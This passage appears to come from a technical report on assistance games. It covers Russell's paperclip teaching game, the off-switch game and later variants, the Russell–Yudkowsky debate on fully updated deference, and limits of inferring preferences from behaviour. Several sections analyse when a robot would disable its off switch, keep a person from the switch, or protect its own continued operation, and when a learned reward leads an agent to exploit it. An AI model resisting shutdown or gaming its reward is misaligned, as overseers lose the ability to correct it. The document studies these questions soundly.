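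The other claim, that the game has only one equilibrium, is also wrong. Suppose Robbie interprets two paperclips as a request for staples and two staples as a request for paperclips. A Harriet who values paperclips at 20¢ and staples at 80¢ will then make two paperclips, worth 40¢, and receive 90 staples, worth $72.00. If she made two staples instead, she would get $1.60 from them but only $18.00 from the 90 paperclips that followed. She has no reason to switch, and neither does Robbie, since the people who make two paperclips do want staples. This backward code is slightly wasteful, because most people have to make the items they like less. But a designer can rule it out only with some reason to expect people to start from the natural code. Russell's procedure provides one by starting from what Harriet would do alone.

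### How much the teaching is worth

Theorem 3 shows that teaching can do better than an expert demonstration, and this game is simple enough to calculate how much better. The averages below are this report's own calculations from the rules of the game. They count both rounds and treat every θ as equally likely.

| Arrangement | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| The robot ignores what she makes | 51.50 |
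| She follows the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| Both use the backward code | 68.28 |
| She gives an expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| She teaches, with cut-offs at 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

With expert demonstration, the two players make 92 of her favourite product, which is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her and 0.75 on average, so the average score is 92 × 0.75 = 69. Teaching changes the outcome only for people between the two cut-offs, who are 10/92 of the total, or about 11%. Their gain is 5 points very close to θ = 0.5 and falls steadily to zero at the cut-offs, so it averages 2.5. Multiplying 2.5 by 10/92 gives an average gain of 0.27 across everyone.

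If the robot knew θ, the person wouldn't have to teach it. She would make two of her favourite item, worth 1.5 on average. The robot would make only the favourite item for 8/9 of people and the mixed batch for the rest, and its output would be worth 67.78 on average. The total is 69.28, so teaching achieves about 98% of the possible improvement over expert demonstration.

But that improvement was tiny. The robot raises the average by 17.5 points just by watching an expert, and deliberate teaching adds only about a quarter of a point. So the game is good evidence that a reason to teach exists, but not that it matters much. The simulated grid provides better evidence of that, because teaching removed most of the robot's regret there.

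The rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 does worse than an expert demonstration, even though it divides people more evenly and so gives the robot more information about θ. Under that rule, a person with θ = 0.35 makes one paperclip and one staple and ends up with 51 points, when 92 staples would have given her 59.8. The robot correctly learns that her preference isn't extreme, but then makes the wrong batch, with equal numbers of each.

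### Why three actions nearly suffice

θ can take infinitely many values, but the human has only three actions with which to communicate hers. These actions work well because the robot has only three batches to choose from, and θ is one number.

The worth of each batch, plotted against θ, is a straight line. The line for 90 staples slopes down from 90 to 0, the line for 90 paperclips slopes up from 0 to 90, and the line for the mixed batch is flat at 50. The best batch is the one whose line is highest, so staples are best from 0 to 4/9, the mixed batch from 4/9 to 5/9, and paperclips from 5/9 to 1. The robot only needs to know which of these three intervals contains θ. The human's actions have the same order (two staples, one of each, two paperclips), so each can stand for one interval.

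The same reasoning works for any reward that is linear in a single θ. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each of the robot's actions is best on at most one interval. If the robot has ten actions at its final step, ten signals are always enough to convey which is best, even if θ has a million possible values. At most nine cutoffs separate the intervals, and the person only has to know which interval contains her θ. Sending a signal may still lower the reward, and in the paperclip game this loss accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.006-point gap between teaching and a robot that knows θ.

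### A third product

If the two of them also make rubber bands, her preferences consist of three weights, a for paperclips, b for staples and c for rubber bands, which again add up to 1. Any two of the weights determine the third, so θ is now two numbers. Each possible set of preferences is a point in a triangle. People who care about only one product are at the corners, and someone who values all three equally is at the center.

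Suppose the robot can make 90 of one product or 50 each of any two. It then has six possible batches instead of three, and each is best for some people. Paperclips alone are better than paperclips and staples when 90a > 50(a + b), or b < 0.8a. The boundary b = 0.8a is a line across the triangle, so people who are indifferent between these two batches differ in how much they care about rubber bands. The region where paperclips and staples are the best batch is a pentagon that borders four of the other five regions.

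With two products, anyone whose preferences shift gradually from staples to paperclips has to pass through indifference, which makes "one of each" a natural signal for the middle. In the triangle, there are many routes from staples to paperclips, and some pass through a strong liking for rubber bands. No single scale puts all these people in order, so cut-offs along one scale are no longer enough.

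Adding a third item also makes it harder for one action to reveal the person's full ranking. In the original game, her ranking is complete once the robot knows she prefers paperclips to staples. If she now makes two paperclips because they are her favourite, the robot learns nothing about whether she prefers staples or rubber bands. Its mean for each of those weights is 7/36, about 0.19. If it then runs out of wire for paperclips, it has no basis for choosing between the other two.

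To measure the loss, suppose the human still has three choices: she can make two paperclips, two staples or two rubber bands. Suppose also that all points in the triangle are equally likely. An expert makes two of her favourite item, whose weight averages 11/18. The robot's best reply is to make 90 more of it, for an average total of 92 × 11/18, or 56.22. If the robot knew all the weights, the average would be 56.61, and it would make a mixed batch for about 18% of people.

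With three actions, teaching achieves none of that improvement, because the expert demonstration is already the best lesson. People who want a mixed batch have no good way to ask for one, even though there are more of them than in the game with two products. She needs all three actions to distinguish the favourites, and if one of them meant "make a mixed batch" instead, the people who lost their signal would lose far more than the others gained.

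If the human can also make one each of any two products, she gains three actions and can signal all six batches. The average then rises to 56.60, again about 98% of the possible improvement. But the one extra product has doubled the number of signals she needs. With ten products and the same kinds of batch, she would need 55 signals, 10 for specialising in one product and 45 for pairs.

How much this difficulty applies to other tasks depends on what the robot has to do. In the grid experiment, teaching reduced regret slightly more when there were ten features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the higher dimension, because an expert path leaves more of the reward unknown and an instructive path can therefore add more information. The human in that experiment could communicate through a whole path rather than a single choice among three. More unknown numbers can thus give her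 more reason to teach, but also make the lesson harder to convey with the actions she has.

### A single exchange rate

The one-number game is useful because its exact solution is short enough for a reader to check every step, which is true of few CIRL games. The robot's reply follows from two inequalities, and the human's lesson follows from two more. When the human teaches instead of just showing, a single point widens into an interval.

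It is this short because the robot already knows almost everything. It knows that Harriet wants office supplies, that her hundredth staple is worth as much to her as her first, and that the prices she puts on a paperclip and a staple add up to a dollar. Russell says that only the ratio of the prices matters, which is true as long as she wants more of both products. The robot still doesn't know how many staples a paperclip is worth to her.

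The robot also cannot do any damage in this game. The worst it can do is make 90 items that are worth nothing to Harriet, and if it is unsure, it can make 50 of each, which is worth exactly 50 to every possible Harriet. A real assistant rarely has an option that is equally good for everyone it might be working for. The game also excludes a Harriet who is harmed by something that the values of paperclips and staples don't cover, such as fumes from the paperclip machine, and one who can use paperclips and staples only in matched pairs. A robot that started with this prior would assign both of them zero probability, and no choice of two items by Harriet could change that.

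## Why an uncertain robot would accept being switched off, 2016 to 2025

In the paperclip game, Harriet never needs to stop Robbie. People will want an off switch on a robot that can do real harm, but almost any goal gives a capable robot a reason to disable the switch. A robot sent to fetch coffee can work out that it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death.

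In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that the robot would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They started instead from a CIRL game.

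### Act, ask or stop

The unknown in the off-switch game is a single number U, the worth to the human of one action, such as waxing the floor. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can wax the floor without giving her a chance to object, for instance by disabling its switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her that it is about to wax the floor, and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

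She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. Suppose it gives a 3/4 chance that she would enjoy a shiny floor (U = 4) and a 1/4 chance that the wax would ruin her old varnish (U = −6). Waxing without asking is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits and she decides correctly, it waxes only when U is 4, so waiting is worth 3. The gain of 1.5 over waxing without asking is the expected damage she prevents.

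A rational human says yes when U is above 0 and no when it is below, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can only pick whichever of waxing and stopping looks better on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The proof that waiting is never worse takes two lines:

max(U, 0) ≥ U and max(U, 0) ≥ 0, whatever U is.

So E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0, which means E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

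Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99% sure that she wants the floor waxed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The robot learns from her answer whether U is positive, which is all it needs to know to decide.

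The proof depends on the human choosing according to U. If lightning might strike the robot while it waits, and it survives to wax the floor with probability p regardless of U, then waiting is worth p·E[U], which is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the robot has no reason to wait. A model that treats the human as a random part of the environment gives the same result, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect with the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found.

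How much the robot gains by waiting depends on how uncertain it is. If its belief about U is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for a rational human is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. Let μ be 1, so that waxing without asking is worth 1. With σ = 2 the robot gives a 31% chance to U being negative, and waiting is worth about 1.40, a gain of 0.40. With σ = 0.5 that chance is only 2.3%, and the gain falls to about 0.004. If μ were −1, the robot would compare waiting with switching itself off, and the gains would be the same. In that case it gains because she might say yes to something it would otherwise not have done.

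### A human who makes mistakes

When the gain is as small as 0.004, it doesn't take much to cancel it. Suppose that with probability ε the human gives the wrong answer, so that she blocks waxing she would have liked or allows waxing she will regret. Write G for E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit if the robot waxes only when it should, and L for E[max(−U, 0)], the expected damage if it waxes when it shouldn't. Acting is worth G − L. Waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which is higher when

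ε < L/(G + L).

With σ = 2, L is about 0.396 and G about 1.396, so the robot should wait if she is wrong less than 22% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.42%, or about one mistake in 240 decisions.

The robot has no reason to ask the person, even if she errs in only 1% of her decisions, because neither answer would persuade it to stop. A "no" from her would raise its probability that U is negative from 2.3% to 70%. But the robot expects an average loss of only about 0.19 if waxing would do harm, and an average gain of about 1 if she would like it. Even after a "no", it would therefore expect waxing to be worth about 0.18.

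A fixed ε is also unkind to her in another way, because real people make most of their mistakes when little depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the Boltzmann formula, with which she lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (They write β for the inverse of the quantity that has this name here.) For a Gaussian belief, waiting turns out to be better exactly when

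β > 2|μ|/σ².

To see why, suppose μ is positive and β equals this limit. The robot then assigns the same probability to her blocking an action worth u as to her blocking one worth −u. On average, her vetoes do as much harm as good, so the robot neither gains nor loses by asking. If she is any more reliable, the robot gains by asking.

| | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that U is negative | 31% | 2.3% |
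| Worth of acting without asking | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of waiting for a rational human | 1.396 | 1.004 |
| Highest fixed error rate at which waiting wins | 22% | 0.42% |
| Lowest β at which waiting wins | 0.5 | 8 |

When deciding about something worth 1, the human would be wrong 38% of the time at β = 0.5 and about once in 3,000 times at β = 8. Halving σ quadruples the β required for the robot to accept being switched off.

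Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general formula that covers other ways of making mistakes, as long as the robot's belief is Gaussian. The robot's gain from waiting is

σ²·E[dπ/dU] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and C is the event that she overrules its best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, like the lightning. The first term measures how much more likely she is to say yes as U rises, and the robot's uncertainty multiplies it. If she were more likely to say no to better actions, waiting would never pay.

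Their example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the passenger is a very poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Under the formula, the same applies to an adult whose judgement the robot thinks is no better than the toddler's.

A designer could make the robot more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this by modelling a population of customers who each give the robot a noisy estimate of U. Programming the robot to think the estimates noisier than they are gave it a stronger incentive to wait, but it was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Exaggerated doubt also makes the robot worse at deciding what to propose (it might ask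 to wax the carpets of a customer who loves them), so the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows everything that matters about the robot's plan, but even a human who never makes mistakes can lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation and finds that this gives the robot new reasons to disable its off switch.

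Suppose the human knows whether her baby will be at home today, and the robot knows whether the tin holds mild or harsh wax. All four combinations are equally likely. Waxing is worth 3 with either wax if the baby is out. If the baby is at home, it is worth 1 with mild wax and −5 with harsh wax. If the robot always asks but can't tell her which wax it has, she says yes when the baby is out and no when the baby is at home, for an average of 1.5. If it asks only when it has the harsh wax and otherwise goes ahead, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement has the robot bypass her half the time, even though both players are perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also shows that a robot can always defer to a human who is rational and fully informed, and that it never needs to defer if it is fully informed itself.

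### Two ways of rebuilding the game

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the human in that analysis makes mistakes. They also thought Gaussian beliefs and Boltzmann choices were often unnatural assumptions. In their version, a player called Nature first draws U and then draws the human's type. One type maximises her true utility, while the other maximises its negative and so always picks the worse option. Each type is rational with respect to the utility function Nature gives her, and the robot sees neither draw.

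This removes the need for any particular bell curve or error formula. Let p₊ and p₋ be the chances that U is positive or negative (with zero counted as positive), e₊ and e₋ its average in each case, and r₊ and r₋ the chances that she decides correctly in each case. Waiting is then worth

p₊r₊e₊ + p₋(1 − r₋)e₋.

The proof gives this formula, but the printed theorem has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋. Since p₋ = 1 − p₊, five numbers determine the robot's choice.

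Separate values for r₊ and r₋ are useful because the two kinds of mistake can reduce the value of waiting by very different amounts. In the varnish example, acting without asking was worth 1.5. If the human is overcautious and wrongly refuses 40% of the time when U is 4, but never makes a mistake when U is −6, waiting is worth 1.8. If she is careless instead, and wrongly agrees 40% of the time when U is −6, waiting is worth 2.4. The robot should ask in both cases. If she makes each mistake 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 1.2, so the robot should not ask.

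Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. This is an odd way to describe someone tired or in a hurry, but it does not affect the calculation in this game. She has only two options, so if she fails to choose the better one, she chooses the worse one, whatever the reason. With ten options the difference would matter, because a tired person usually picks something reasonable, while a minimiser picks the worst option.

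Their other complaint is harder to answer. The robot in Wängberg and colleagues' game never learns anything about the human's preferences before it decides. Benavoli and colleagues add this learning step by turning the off-switch problem into a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The human's message is a list of choices she has made, and the robot uses it to estimate her utility function. In their example, she chooses between risottos that differ only in the amount of butter and reports comparisons such as "6.5 is better than 3.5". The robot starts with a probability distribution over her possible utility functions and updates it on her comparisons. It then considers a new recipe and can cook it, do nothing, or propose it and let her decide.

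She is *boundedly rational*, which here means that random noise affects how good each recipe seems to her, so she may get close comparisons wrong. The noise affects both her message and her final decision. Benavoli and colleagues prove four results:

- If she is rational and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never worse than the alternatives.
- If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
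- If she is boundedly rational and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she is boundedly rational and the robot is uncertain, it depends on the numbers.

So when the human can make mistakes, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty is not always enough. The robot with σ = 0.5 was uncertain and would still have bypassed a person who errs 1% of the time.

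A robot that stores only its best guess about her taste, without recording how uncertain it is, will act as if it knows her taste, whether or not the guess is right. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate people's utilities with models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes deferred, and the choice among three approximations for computing it made little difference. The first finding follows from the proof. The second is more useful, since exact Bayesian inference is usually too slow and the simulation suggests that a faster approximation would be enough.

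They also consider a robot that is penalised for asking. If it is certain of her utility, it will never ask, even if she is perfectly rational, because it already knows her answer. An uncertain robot will ask only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.5, the gain from asking a rational human was 0.004, so a robot that counts one second of her annoyance as 0.01 would wax without asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the robot for messaging them.

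All four results assume that the human and the robot start with the same prior and both know it. Benavoli and colleagues say this is unlikely in practice. They also extend the analysis to people who cannot rank some pairs of options, and reach similar conclusions.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the original game, the human's decision whether to switch the robot off is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. If there are other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to go ahead.

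The problem of *fully updated deference* is an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example. A robot thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and gives each a one in three chance. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and runs for the off switch. The robot can now rule out blue paperclips, but it doesn't know which of the other two she wants.

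Suppose a robot can make two products, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If it doesn't know which is right, it can expect 0.5, whether it picks one at random or makes half of each. If it expects people to achieve 0.7 without it, it should accept being switched off. This argument for deference under uncertainty would look even stronger with thousands of possible products, because a guess would be worth much less.

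But the robot could also keep her away from the switch, find out whether she wants red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make what she wants, for a value close to 1. Finding out may be as easy as asking her. The robot's reason to defer was that she knew what she wanted, and it loses that reason once it can learn this without giving up control.

The robot also does not have to become certain before this happens. In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky says that it will stop exploring once it expects no further evidence that could settle its remaining doubts. It then acts on the average of what it still considers possible, like the robot in an apprenticeship game after the learning phase. It can also foresee this point, so it has a reason to protect itself now so that it is still running then.

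The waxing robot's deference can fade quickly. Suppose it starts with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and each day it observes some of her reaction to shiny floors, which it treats as a measurement of U with a standard error of 2. After 15 days, σ has fallen to 0.5. If the mean is still 1, the highest error rate the robot will tolerate in her has dropped from 22% to 0.42%. A commenter on the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that a distribution over rewards matters only while there is something left to learn about them, but does not find fully updated deference a very compelling objection.

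If the robot has correctly learned after 15 days that she likes a waxed floor, she may be glad that it has stopped asking. But people want an off switch mostly as insurance in case the robot learns the wrong thing. Suppose U is really −1, but she is too polite to show it, so her reactions look 2 points more favourable than her real opinion. The robot doesn't allow for politeness, so after 15 days its mean is again about 1 and its σ is 0.5. It has stopped asking, even though she dislikes the waxed floor and most needs it to ask.

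### Whether the final belief can be trusted

Russell replied to the blog post, and Astral Codex Ten published his comments with Yudkowsky's answers. His main objection was that the robot in the example can become sure that people want a universe full of paperclips only if it starts with a faulty prior that gives every other possibility zero probability. He argued that a sensible prior would be broad and weak. The robot would narrow it gradually, and while it had more to learn, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep watching.

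Suppose the robot with three theories had a fourth, that people want no office supplies and would like it to stop. If she screamed and ran for the switch, that would be strong evidence for the fourth theory. Asking her would confirm it, and the robot would stop because that is what she wants. If the truth is among the robot's theories and it interprets the evidence correctly, further learning leads it towards the truth, and she has less and less reason to stop it.

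Russell also argues that the extra option, "stay on and keep observing", is an action like any other, so it can take the place of waxing in the off-switch game. The robot should announce that it would like to stay on and let the human decide. It can skip asking only if it already knows what she will say, for instance because staying on is guaranteed to be harmless. It should ask if it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

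This is correct within the game. If she is rational and knows how much the robot's staying on would be worth to her, the two-line proof applies to staying on just as it did to waxing. But the error threshold applies too, so a robot that is nearly sure it would do enormous good by staying on will tolerate only a tiny chance that she switches it off by mistake. Yudkowsky's robot believes that the people running for the switch are making that mistake.

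Russell suggests that even if the robot's prior leaves out the true utility function, people would probably still be far better off with the robot than without it, as long as the prior includes a function under which they get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone would get that close. He worries that, for any learning rule people now know how to state, the robot will settle on a belief whose average is far from human values, and that a powerful system that maximises this average will destroy everything people care about.

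Russell and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether learning values is better than writing them down. Russell compares it to computing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but people can write an algorithm and prove it correct, which he counts as real progress. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. He replies that a perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to switch off, while a rule with one line missing would produce a machine that doesn't let anyone put the line back, so neither machine has a working off switch in the sense he wants.

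Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky to whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, and does not pick a winner. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds; otherwise Russell's does. The mathematics of the off-switch game doesn't settle this, because every expected value in it is an average over the robot's own beliefs. The theorem shows that a robot that thinks U could be positive or negative will expect to gain by asking a rational human. It doesn't show that the robot's probabilities are accurate, and the example of the polite owner's robot shows that following Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this either.

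Russell's argument shows that a designer needs a prior that includes the truth and a correct account of how behaviour reveals it. Yudkowsky's shows that the off switch does not protect against mistakes in either, because the same mistakes that lead the robot to the wrong goal also lead it to discount the person who objects. Uncertainty still helps while the robot is learning, which may take a long time, and people can use that time to notice and fix mistakes.

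More recent work tries to separate the shutdown command from the robot's opinion of its own plans. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act in an assistance game, and the human sends her command together with her preferences about the acts. The robot should neither block the shutdown nor provoke it, and should do its job well the rest of the time. Her preferences about shutdown should also be independent of her other preferences, so being confident that she likes waxed floors would give the robot no reason to think she wants it to stay on. But because the robot still aims to satisfy her preferences, it must at least be right that she wants it to stop when she tells it to.

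## What behaviour cannot reveal and what the model leaves out, from 2017

Even when the unknown is a single number, the uncertain robot that Russell describes can misread people's behaviour or start with a prior that excludes the true value.

### The same choices from different people

Suppose that Harriet makes mistakes in the way the Boltzmann formula describes, and that she thinks only about the two items she makes herself. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ). The *log-odds* of paperclips against staples, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are then

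β(2θ − 2(1 − θ)) = β(4θ − 2).

If θ = 0.75 and β = 1, the log-odds are 1. They are also 1 if θ = 0.6 and β = 2.5, so a clumsy person with a strong preference for paperclips makes the same choices as a careful person with a weaker one. They are 1 again if θ = 0.25 and β = −1, which describes a person who prefers staples but tends to pick whatever she likes less.

The option of making one of each doesn't help to tell these people apart. It is worth 1 to all of them, so the log-odds of two paperclips against one of each are β(2θ − 1), half of the first figure. The log-odds of one of each against two staples are the same. Harriet's behaviour therefore depends only on the product β(2θ − 1), which is 0.5 for everyone in the table below. All four make two paperclips 50.6% of the time, one of each 30.7% and two staples 18.6%, so watching for longer doesn't help the robot distinguish them.

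| θ | β | Best batch for the robot to make | Worth of that batch | Worth of 90 paperclips | Chance that she takes two of each over one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 90 paperclips | 67.5 | 67.5 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 54 | 92% |
| 0.55 | 5 | 50 of each | 50 | 49.5 | 99% |
| 0.25 | −1 | 90 staples | 67.5 | 22.5 | 27% |

How much the confusion matters depends on what the robot will do. A robot that assumes β = 1 will infer that θ is 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. That is right for the first two people. The third person loses only half a point, but the fourth loses 45.

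The last column shows how the robot can learn both β and θ. When Harriet chooses between one of each and two of each, the larger set is worth exactly 1 more to her whatever θ is, so the log-odds of her choosing it are β. Once the robot knows β, it can infer θ from her other choices. But this works only because the robot assumes that Harriet wants more office supplies. If she hated clutter and reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, she would make the same choices here too.

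### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The general problem is worse, because people can be irrational in more ways than one number can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, replace β with a *planner*, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, and the robot sees only the policy that the two produce together. Even if the robot knows this policy perfectly, every reward function fits it, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

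The robot has no safe policy either. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function. Amin and Singh's observer could learn more by adding tea to the kitchen and watching again, but only because it assumed that people choose optimally.

An obvious reply is that the robot should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can generate the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

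- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it would have to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be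 written as a very short program.

A simpler result doesn't need the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward in the sensible pair, and changing the planner to reverse the sign before it plans, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program only slightly longer. The robot therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether people want something or its opposite. If it gives both explanations equal weight, the mean reward of every outcome is zero. A deployed robot acts on the mean reward, so it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

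In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the winning hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he holds it. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the call.

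An observer could tell whether Alice is after the money or after Bob by looking at the procedure in her head. She is after the money if she calculates from the cards, and after Bob if she studies his behaviour. But the observer would first have to know which of her thoughts are about the cards and which are about Bob, and thoughts in a brain aren't labelled by subject.

### What else the robot could go on

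People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A robot would also need some of these assumptions, such as that Harriet wants more office supplies or that β is positive.

The assumptions must be strong enough to rule out absurd explanations without being false. They consider Boltzmann choice too strong an assumption, because people make systematic mistakes, and a robot that treats repeated mistakes as random will draw the wrong conclusion from them. They cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. Another approach they find promising starts with a planner close to the Boltzmann one and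 adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

Other kinds of evidence may help too. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) studies people whose β varies between comparisons because some differences are easier to notice than others. If people split evenly between two options, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice.

Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is obvious. The majority is right in every comparison, yet a standard model with a single β, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A because people chose B over C so often.

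Inattention also makes each choice less informative, even when the robot knows β. If two options differ by 1 in worth, the robot must observe at least 4 choices to identify the better one with 95% reliability when β is 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The participants' values of β differed by a factor of six. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

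That is still very little information per choice, and judging angles differs from having preferences. Response times may not reveal the sign of β either, since someone who reliably picks the worse option could be just as quick as someone who reliably picks the better one.

### Mistaking means for ends

A choice can also mislead the robot about whether a person wants a thing for its own sake. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she likes vegetables would cook more of them.

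Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which this seemingly small error leads to the worst possible policy. The robot starts in a common state, where it earns 0. It can stay there or try to move on, which usually fails. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where it earns a large reward and returns to the start.

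Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. The best policy is to always move. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the robot's reward function gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, because being there is a step towards the goal. Under this function, a robot that makes round trips earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while a robot that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. So the robot goes there and never leaves, and the person loses a point at every step, which is the worst result any policy could produce.

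A much smaller error is enough to make the robot get stuck. Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of a state's true reward and its value, the future reward it makes possible. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is about 97, close to the goal's 99, if the common state counts as 0. With these numbers, the robot gets stuck once the mixture contains just over 2% value. The goal is worth far more per visit, but the robot can rarely reach it, whereas it can collect the mistaken reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

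A common method of reward learning can produce the confusion by itself. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices, assuming they judged only the rewards along the way. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where each stretch leads. They prove that the program then learns the value function instead of the reward function if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example, this makes the robot get stuck whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

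Something similar has happened in practice. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients first practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A therapist that earns reward for each short success, and loses its source of reward when the patient recovers, might never move the patient beyond the first minute.

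The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. In principle, inference with the Boltzmann formula avoids the problem, because Q already includes future reward. But the robot then has to know what Alice believes about the future. If she eats ice cream because she wrongly thinks it cures colds, a robot that assumes her beliefs are accurate will conclude that she loves the taste.

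### A harm outside the model

So a robot can be wrong about how people choose, and its model can also leave out something they care about. The following version of the paperclip game is an invented example.

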